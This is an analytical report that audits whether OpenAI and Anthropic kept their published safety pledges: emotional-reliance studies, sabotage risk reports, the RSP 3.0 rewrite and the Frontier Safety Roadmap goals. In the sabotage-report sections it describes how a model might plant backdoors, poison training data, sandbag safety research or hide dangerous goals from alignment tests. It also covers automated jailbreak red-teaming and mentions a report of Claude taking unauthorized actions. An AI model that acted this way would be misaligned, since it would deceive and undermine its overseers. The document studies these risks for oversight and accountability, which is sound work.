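| Study emotional reliance | 8 August 2024 | Two studies, 21 March 2025 | 7 months | Kept |
| Study audio combined with other features | 8 August 2024 | The same studies | 7 months | Kept in part |
| Make GPT-5 safer on distress and build better benchmarks | August 2025 | Update on 3 October, test results on 27 October | 2 to 3 months | Kept |
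| Test future models for emotional reliance | 27 October 2025 | GPT-5.1 card, November 2025 | About 2 weeks | Kept so far |
| Monitor GPT-4o's risks and update safeguards | 8 August 2024 | Estimate of emotional attachment, 27 October 2025 | 14 months | Cannot be told |

The first verdict depends on when the study was due. If an undated pledge is due by the release of the next comparable model, the natural choice is GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and OpenAI was months early. A stricter auditor could choose GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released as a research preview in late February 2025, but the studies would then be about three weeks late, which hardly matters in this case.

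OpenAI promised continuous monitoring, but its published evidence shows only that it looked on particular occasions. The March paper used live conversations, the October post gave an estimate for all users, and the August 2026 card referred to trials with real users. None of these shows whether the company kept monitoring in between, so the verdict on monitoring is "cannot be told".

### Did the product move faster than the research?

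Judging by the dates alone, OpenAI's work on emotional reliance came late. Phang and colleagues began assembling their groups of users in the last quarter of 2024, after OpenAI had released Advanced Voice Mode. By the time they published, ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users. OpenAI shipped an update with published results on emotional reliance about two months after what it said in the GPT-5 card, but almost 14 months after its original warning.

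*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum and found that signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o launched. The researchers argue that their monitoring system could have detected the trend months before it became a public issue. They also found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, while OpenAI's own estimate of how often people use ChatGPT in this way was 1.9%. The two figures are compatible because people who post complaints are not typical users. But the gap supports the researchers' point that a rare kind of use can matter a great deal to the people involved.

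OpenAI says that the relevant conversations are extremely rare and hard to detect, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. It described the March studies as an attempt to stay ahead of emerging challenges. In the GPT-4o card, it had also argued that it needed a more diverse population of users to define the risk. These arguments have some merit. A company can't observe how millions of people come to depend on a product before they have it, and the October guidelines on emotional reliance built on the company's earlier research, so the studies did contribute to a safeguard.

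The argument is weaker for the trial, which needed about 1,000 paid volunteers, specially configured accounts and 28 days. OpenAI could have run something similar before it offered voice conversations widely. The results would probably not have justified holding the feature back, given how well the voice groups did, but OpenAI would have learned sooner that it needed to watch its heaviest users.

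It's also hard to say how much the pledges influenced what OpenAI did. By October 2025 the company had other reasons to act, including the #Keep4o protests and an August lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide.

The 2025 studies did not include teenagers. OpenAI first published separate safety scores for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance, on 6 August 2026, almost two years after the GPT-4o card.

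## Has Anthropic published the risk reports it promised?

Anthropic has published the risk reports it promised, but there is disagreement about whether one was late and whether the evidence in them supports their conclusions. Its pledges are easier to check than OpenAI's plans for research on emotional reliance, which OpenAI never promised to publish. Anthropic has promised specific documents, and since February 2026 it has promised them on a timetable.

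### What a sabotage risk report argues

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own, does something misaligned that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes hallucinations and misuse by users. Because the catastrophe comes later, the act itself could be small. For example, a model that helps to build its successor could plant a backdoor in code, poison training data or deliberately do poor work on safety research.

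Under the framework in force in October 2025, Anthropic had to make a full argument about such risks once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. No model had reached that point, but the company wanted to learn what writing the argument would involve. It called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because the document described the existing level of risk and did not claim that the company had met a standard.

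Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, illustrates the argument. It starts with what one would expect from earlier models and the incentives in training, including how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model by accident. It then describes the alignment tests, in which Anthropic found no coherent dangerous goals. Next, it argues that the model could not have hidden such goals during those tests, partly because the model is unreliable at complex tasks.

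That last step supports the one before it but gets weaker as models improve. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, thezvi writes that Anthropic by then opened its case by claiming that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The company acknowledged that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

In the pilot, Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low" but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and an internal Anthropic team each reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts as well as the public text. Both reviewers accepted the risk level but doubted some of the evidence. Anthropic sent out its main draft on 20 August but did not publish until 28 October, by which time it had newer models that the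 report covered only briefly.

### The pledge in the Opus 4.5 card

A month later, in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic pledged to write risk reports for frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did not write one for Opus 4.5 itself. Instead, it ran a preliminary alignment audit and said it could make at least as strong a case for the model as it had for Opus 4.

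Anthropic's Opus 4.5 pledge was to write risk reports, with no deadline for publishing them. Opus 4.6 was the first test, and Anthropic kept the pledge. It had already prepared the report when it launched the model, promised to publish it "shortly after", and did so within about a week.

Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card's restatement of the pledge by restoring the word "frontier", but the restatement still omits "clearly", which appears in Anthropic's policy log for 10 February. The omission made no difference to Opus 4.6, which got its report anyway. But the corrected wording would cover a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5, which the original pledge would not.

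The outside review of the Opus 4.6 report took longer. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version and published its review on 12 March. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, for more than two weeks.

### A timetable replaces the pledge

RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Besides dropping the old commitment to pause development, it introduced a new schedule for reporting on risk. In section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Two kinds of event require an update between reports:

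- When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis.
- When it determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish the same kind of discussion.

The new rule is broader than the Opus 4.5 pledge because Risk Reports also cover biological and chemical weapons and automated research. But it is looser about when an update is required. It compares each new model with the models Anthropic has most recently analysed, whereas the old pledge always used Opus 4.5 for comparison. A series of modest upgrades might therefore never trigger an update, even if the last model were far stronger than the first. The regular reports would still cover that model, but possibly months later.

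Anthropic announced the new system openly and described it as a comprehensive rewrite, but it did not note the end of the sabotage-report pledge in either its policy log or the policy's own change log. The verdict "changed openly" is therefore slightly generous. A reader who knew only the Opus 4.5 card could easily find Risk Reports but would have to work out that they had replaced sabotage reports.

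Anthropic's first report under the new rule, *Risk Report* (2026), is dated February. The second came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about a safeguard gap that the report disclosed. That was 171 days after RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February, ten days inside the six-month limit. Anthropic would have missed the limit only if the first report had appeared before 14 February, when the policy was not yet in force. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

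Under RSP 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was public on the day the report came out. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, lets the company choose a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier. For its August report, Anthropic chose 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication, so it did not have to include Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July. The company logged the rule change and said staff could be more thorough if they didn't have to add very recent events at short notice. That seems fair for a 186-page document, and Opus 5's own system card included a risk assessment.

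The August report was also substantive. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and had disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. According to thezvi, the company also revised February's rating to "low". The blogger was initially sceptical of Risk Reports but now thought Anthropic was revealing a lot of alarming information it could have kept to itself.

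### METR's objections to the February report

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR mainly criticized Anthropic's survey of its own staff, the same kind of evidence the company had relied on in the Opus 4.6 card. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". It focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that a model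 could substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that had come out since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field. This later evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but less so about the process, because it came too late to justify the decision to release the model.

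METR wrote two versions of this review, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of edits it expected Anthropic to make. The edits don't seem to have been large enough to settle the dispute, since the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had followed the same procedure with the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, expecting the public text to resemble a draft it had received on 3 March.

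In both cases METR described the edits as expected, not finished, so its reviews don't establish that Anthropic made them. As of 26 May, Anthropic's policy log listed the original sabotage report but no revised edition of either document. This is only weak evidence that the edits weren't made, because Anthropic could have replaced a file without logging it. The expectation came from METR, not from one of Anthropic's safety documents, so it doesn't count as a pledge here and gets no outcome code.

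The August report is more encouraging. METR had recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning of progress. thezvi describes a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The unreleased internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of around 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. CoBench is the sort of evidence METR had asked for, though nobody has shown that METR's criticism led to the test.

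### Was the Mythos Preview update late?

The most serious accusation of a missed deadline concerns Mythos Preview and comes from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*. According to the post, Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February, the day RSP 3.0 took effect, and announced it on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, which gives companies and other organisations access to the model so that they can find security holes in important software. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document about the danger of the model acting against its developers' wishes, the same day.

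But some outsiders already had the model. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and said many partners had been using it "for several weeks". More than 40 other organisations received access.

Whether the update was late depends on three words in the policy. No one disputes that the update exists or that Mythos Preview was a big step up, and Anthropic's card called it a "striking leap."

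**"Publicly deploy."** RSP 3.0 does not define the phrase. The result under each plausible definition is:

| If "publicly deploy" means | The update was due | Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model to anyone outside the company | When the first partners got access | Weeks late |
| Announcing the release | 7 April | On time |
| Opening the model to the general public | Not yet | Before it had to |

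The post's author favours the first definition. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic quoted the rule about models that are "significantly more capable" and said it applied to this model, which suggests that Anthropic regarded a release to a limited set of organisations as public. If so, it is unclear why giving access to 40 more organisations should count as public when earlier access for Microsoft and Google did not.

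One commenter replied that the natural test is whether an ordinary member of the public can use the model, and in April none could. On this view, Anthropic may have copied the paragraph from an older card, or drafted it when it still planned a general release. Another commenter objected to this defence, complaining that Anthropic repeatedly implies it will do something and, when challenged, falls back on what it technically said.

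The general-public reading fits ordinary English best, but it doesn't fit the policy as a whole. RSP 3.0 has only two categories, publicly deployed and internally deployed models, and a model running at a dozen other companies is clearly not internal. Under the announcement reading, the update was not late, but a company could also give a powerful model to any number of partners without having to report anything until it announced the model. The first reading is probably the best of the three, and under it the update was late.

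Under the rule for internal models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that a model is covered. It published its update 42 days after internal use began. If it made the determination on the first day of use, the deadline was 26 March and it was 12 days late. If it made the determination on 8 March or later, it was on time. Only Anthropic knows the date. The policy sets no time limit for making the determination, so the company could comply by delaying it.

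The 30-day rule applies only if the model poses "significant risks above and beyond" those of the public models. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a rise from one very low level to another counts as significant. Claude thought there was a strong case that it does, and pointed out that Anthropic had said the model could "significantly affect" the company's previous risk assessment. The author was less convinced, because a company can analyse a risk at length and still conclude that the increase is small.

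The policy also automatically covers any internal model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic's staff were widely using Mythos Preview as an autonomous agent, but the author guesses that the company would not have counted this as such research.

The author thought Anthropic had probably broken the rule on public deployment, but was unsure whether it had broken the 30-day rule. They did not think the delay itself mattered much for safety, but worried that a company unable to follow its own checklist in an easy case may do worse in hard ones, under more time pressure.

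Anthropic did not reply in the discussion under the post. It has admitted to small lapses before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. Its policy log has no comparable entry about Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has since reworded the rules. Version 3.1, published five days before the Mythos announcement, changed the test for internal models to compare them with models covered by an earlier Risk Report. Anthropic did not list this among the main changes. By version 3.4, the test is whether an internal model's risks "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed. This makes it clearer that the test is about the increase in risk. But the section still doesn't define a public deployment or set a deadline for making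 the determination.

Anthropic's practice may have improved more than its wording. Its August report describes a review that now takes place before staff start using a new model. Thezvi notes that the review is short and consists mostly of discussions among senior people, but it should at least mean that somebody considers the risk beforehand rather than weeks later.

### Updates for later models

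Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic judged that most of its new models did not advance the frontier. It said this of Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and in July it judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. None of these three models needed an update under the "significantly more capable" rule, though each card includes a risk assessment. The exception was Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic described in June as the most capable it had ever trained. Its card includes an assessment of the overall risk.

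Anthropic's first release after the August report was Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out 18 days later, on 1 September. Anthropic called the model its most capable to date. The system card explains how the model changes the analysis in the last Risk Report and updates the claims about alignment risk, which stayed at "low". METR also tested the model, and Anthropic described the results as consistent with its own assessment of automated research. Anthropic therefore published the update that the rule would require for a model "significantly" more capable than Mythos 5, whether or not this one was. Its later releases, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, still need the same check.

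| Pledge | What Anthropic did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly better than Opus 4.5 | Wrote one for Opus 4.6, then moved to Risk Reports | Changed openly |
| Publish the Opus 4.6 report shortly after launch | Published it on 10 February 2026 | Kept |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Published the second within 171 days | Kept |
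| Update the analysis on publicly deploying a much stronger model: Mythos Preview | Published on 7 April, weeks after the first partners got access | Kept late, on the most likely reading |
| Update it within 30 days of determining that an internal model is covered: Mythos Preview | Published 42 days after internal use began | Cannot be told |
| Update it for a much stronger public model: Mythos 5.1 | Included the update in the card | Kept |
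| Work towards outside review of Risk Reports | METR reviewed part of the February report | Kept in part |
| Commission an outside check of compliance about once a year | First due around February 2027 under RSP 3.0 | Still open |

The verdict on outside review could get worse. RSP 3.0 requires a full review only when a report both covers models that could dramatically speed up research and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report anyway, but thezvi notes that it had not.

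The yearly compliance check could settle the 30-day question, because a reviewer with access to internal records could find out when Anthropic made its determination about Mythos Preview. The check covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

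## Why did Anthropic replace some commitments with goals it grades itself?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and introduced the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It said this was mainly because it did not want to be bound to stop if its competitors kept going, and because it had found that strict danger thresholds put pressure on its staff to conclude that a model fell below them. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the new goals. By early December it had reported meeting most of those that had come due, though it admitted gaps in two.

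### What RSP 3.0 removed and added

Earlier versions of the RSP paired levels of dangerous capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its models would give little help to novices trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had committed to pause if a model was about to reach a capability level whose protections were not ready.

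That commitment always had an exception. GovAI explains that the 2023 version allowed one only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

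In RSP 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and reporting on the risk of sabotage by its models. The harder measures, including security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic weakened its promises about future protections but did not lower any already in place.

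In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The promise applies only to models that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the situation that worried most supporters of the old commitment.

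Anthropic added the Risk Reports, moves towards outside review, and the Roadmap. It describes the Roadmap goals as public goals that it will openly grade, not "hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's official reason is that if one careful company stops development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

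Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had earlier said that setting tests and thresholds had proved surprisingly hard, because there is a wide range of models that nobody can confidently call either safe or dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives the fullest explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He emphasizes the same uncertain range, which he calls the "grey zone". Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but more than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

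Some people hoped that one company's pause would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, because it could not show that its models were dangerous. Its competitors would carry on, and the company would have sacrificed a great deal for little public benefit.

When Anthropic's staff assessed new models, they knew that declaring a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would trigger the pause. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

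An insider gains little by admitting to such pressure, which makes this part of the account more believable. It also fits how Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 earlier the same month, when it relied on impressions and a small staff survey to decide that the model fell below a threshold. Crossing that threshold required a written safety argument, not a pause, so less was at stake.

But the pressure came from both the severe penalty and Anthropic's role in judging its own models, and Anthropic removed only the penalty. An outside body could have decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have relieved the pressure on staff and kept the threshold at least partly binding. Karnofsky would probably answer that this doesn't help if the pause itself is a bad idea, and he thinks a binding promise to pause unilaterally was never wise.

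His other argument, about what motivates a large company, is that the old policy worked well when it set a target that staff could reach. Protecting models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on weapons topics required help from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the RSP. The next level required protecting models from state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that within about two years, short of pausing or something close to it. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

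Karnofsky concluded that goals should be "ambitious but achievable". His analogy is that someone chasing a personal record will run a faster 5K than someone chasing the world record. Missing a Roadmap goal embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and hurts performance reviews. He accepts that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training models, and he isn't certain it will be enough.

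### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic had already had trouble with a smaller promise in its 2023 policy, which was to define ASL-4 before training models that needed ASL-3, the level below it. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, critics accused it of letting that promise lapse.

Anthropic had described dangers beyond ASL-3 two months before the release, though it had probably begun training the model by then. According to its policy log, it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two and gave more detail on the safeguards each would require. It had done much less to define the protections. GovAI found that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and Karnofsky agrees that the old policy gave little detail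 about them.

Karnofsky's explanation is that the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". That is a good reason not to have promised a definition, but a weaker one for leaving it unfinished, since Anthropic could have published a draft and listed the parts it could not yet specify. During the debate over RSP 3.0, a critic complained that people had warned Anthropic early on that its criteria were too ambiguous. A defender of the company asked who had proposed clearer criteria at the time and said that, as far as they knew, nobody had.

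The ASL-4 promise is best described as partly kept. In February 2026 Anthropic openly abandoned the approach behind it. The company said that fixed lists of controls for future levels were too rigid, and that it now preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

### How the Roadmap goals turned out

Anthropic (2026) keeps a numbered log of changes on the Roadmap page, with 12 entries between 2 April and 19 October. One entry only corrects a mistyped date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the full wording of each goal the company completed or significantly changed, so outsiders can compare the outcome with the original goal.

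Much of the work is internal, so a strict auditor might mark several goals "cannot be told". The verdicts below rely on Anthropic's statements about what it did, but not necessarily on its opinion of whether that was enough.

| Original goal | Target date | Outcome | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Kept | It had started two, according to its log entry of 2 April |
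| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | 1 April 2026, then six weeks | Kept | It finished the report on 29 March and decided on 5 May that a new dated goal would not help |
| Finish the first phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Changed openly | It moved the deadline to put resources into broader security work |
| The same phase, with the new deadline | 30 September 2026 | Kept in part | It "broadly achieved" the substance but did not focus on physical controls |
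| Publish ambitious policy proposals on AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Kept, or up to a week late | On 8 July it said its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Kept | The prototype runs on its production systems |
| Make its checks on Claude's alignment more complete and systematic | 1 October 2026 | Kept in part | It did less red-teaming than intended and retired the goal |
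| Build internal red-teaming that matches or beats its bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Kept | It matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| Publish a proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Still open | None needed yet |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Still open | None needed yet |
| Automate investigations of attacks; monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open | None needed yet |
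| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open | It has added data-centre and platform security to the goal |

The most impressive result is in automated red-teaming. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for finding jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027 but reported that it had done so on 6 October. It tested its automated system on eight questions from the bounty programme, against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

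But the comparison is narrower than the goal. Anthropic had set out to cover both chemical and biological weapons, but its published results mention only biological classifiers. Beating the best human entry on each question also doesn't prove that the system found as wide a variety of jailbreaks as hundreds of people would. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set. It plans a longer blog post, but for now outsiders can't see how it scored the entries.

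Anthropic's extreme-security project was meant to show how the company's daily work would change under very strict security, including networks cut off from the internet. The first phase was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic extended it to 30 September. It had decided that broader security improvements would do more good, and it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.

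In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory, built prototype environments and begun testing how much they slowed down work. It had not focused on matching physical controls, which were part of the project's description. "Kept in part" seems a fairer grade for this goal than "kept", because Anthropic claimed only to have "broadly achieved the substantive components" and did not report any estimate of timelines. A lenient auditor could still choose "kept", because the first phase did not explicitly include the physical controls.

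The second security project went better. It was meant to check that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that Anthropic could detect whether anyone had secretly swapped or altered the model. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all the text passing through its internal systems, which caught one harmless fault.

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its report on the problem three days early, then decided not to set a new Roadmap goal, saying other internal processes would continue the work. The original wording allowed this, so Anthropic kept its pledge. But instead of a dated goal, the public got an undated promise that Anthropic would explain its thinking later.

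The **alignment goal** had the weakest result, though alignment is arguably the most important subject. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a public document called its Constitution, and the goal was to check more systematically that Claude does. Anthropic says it kept the document up to date, measured models against it and used interpretability (methods for studying a model's internal workings) in all its recent system cards. It says it also tested its alignment arguments on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

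Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, though this one could still catch a problem in a future model's training data.

The shortfall on red-teaming is harder to excuse because Anthropic gave no reason for it. When Anthropic set the goal, it had moderate confidence in the interpretability part of its alignment assessments and high confidence in the rest, though it noted that it had more red-teaming to do. It later reported success on interpretability but fell short on red-teaming. It retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, and said it would think about which goals are most useful for alignment.

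That leaves the Roadmap without a dated alignment goal. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic's own plans for models that can automate research included alignment assessments backed by adversarial red-teaming, and on the Roadmap it says such models could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027. It has kept only a minimum promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Until July, this promise was stricter because the 90 days ran from an internal update to the Constitution, whether or not Anthropic had deployed a model trained on it. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

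Anthropic's goal of publishing a proposal by 15 December was still open on 5 December. The proposal is meant to cover how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation. He wrote that the company had already begun working with such evaluators, so it seems likely to have something to publish. But he called the essay an "early outline", and Anthropic would need to answer the questions about funding, access and independence before the goal counts as met.

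The January goal on the pace of AI development is easier to keep, because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

### What self-grading can establish

Without the log, outsiders would know much less about this work. Nobody outside the company would have noticed a missed internal deadline for a security inventory, and Anthropic volunteered that its red-teaming had fallen short. GovAI values the Roadmap because it gives near-term steps that people can track, while the old policy referred to ASL-4 protections without explaining how the company would achieve them.

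GovAI also warns that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". The company sets the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses which details to redact. It says the redactions protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, which is plausible for security work. All full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted version, so exaggerating would carry some risk of exposure, but these readers all work for Anthropic or help govern it.

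Karnofsky's argument about pressure also applies here. If staff felt pushed to find that a model was below a threshold, they may also feel pushed to find that a goal was "broadly achieved", especially if performance reviews depend on it. The pressure is probably milder, since missing a Roadmap goal harms the company far less than a pause would, but this also gives the company less reason to meet the goal. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on the goals, which would be easier to verify than the quality of the results.

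### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of RSP 3.0 object more to the removal of the promise to pause than to the new goals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected the company to adjust its protections as it learned more, but not to drop the promise.

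Karnofsky replied that he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what to whom. His older writing mentions escape clauses, and he had described regulation, not voluntary pauses, as the way such policies would reduce risk. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

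Critics had quoted one participant as saying that the RSP set out clear conditions for a pause. That participant gave a narrower defence, saying that the text was clear even though Anthropic could later change it. A critic answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. This overstates the point, since a promise still has some force if abandoning it would hurt the company. But outsiders did misunderstand what limited Anthropic's freedom. They thought it was the conditions for a pause, when it was really whether Anthropic's leaders would still want the policy once following it required sacrifices.

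GovAI's researchers also reacted badly at first but became more positive after studying the change. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else, which GovAI preferred. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

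The argument was still going on in the autumn. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had listed RSP 3.0 among Anthropic's failings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi, reports that Amodei accepted some of Calvin's other criticisms in an exchange with him but defended this change as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic has since used that flexibility to slow down. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies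 are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) adds that the delay could grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

These decisions support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But they count against the argument about competition, because Anthropic evidently thought it could slow down alone for at least six weeks. Anthropic would presumably reply that the old policy might have required a pause of years. That is a good reason to drop an unlimited commitment, but Anthropic could have replaced it with a limited one, such as a minimum delay whenever its security falls short of a stated standard. Outsiders learn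 about a pause only when Anthropic announces it, and they have no basis for expecting another.

### When is it fair to revise a pledge?

Anthropic says it will try not to make a Roadmap goal less ambitious just because it "can't execute". This rule is sensible, but outsiders can rarely check whether Anthropic follows it, because a company that failed may give the same explanation as one that changed its mind. They can more easily check when a change was announced. If a company revises a pledge after the deadline, it may be renaming a failure, but if it does so earlier, no one can see whether it would have met the original pledge.

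A company's reason for changing a pledge should also relate to the pledge's purpose. New evidence can be a good reason, as with the biology test that Anthropic has come to doubt, and so can finding that other work would reduce more risk. Commercial inconvenience is a poorer reason, particularly when the pledge was meant to hold the company back once restraint became expensive. If people relied on the pledge, the company owes them either a replacement that serves a similar purpose or a plain statement that they have lost something.

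Moving the deadline for the extreme-security project passes easily. Anthropic announced the change in advance, gave a reason related to safety, set a new date and then did most of the work. The decision on data retention also passes, because the original goal allowed for it.

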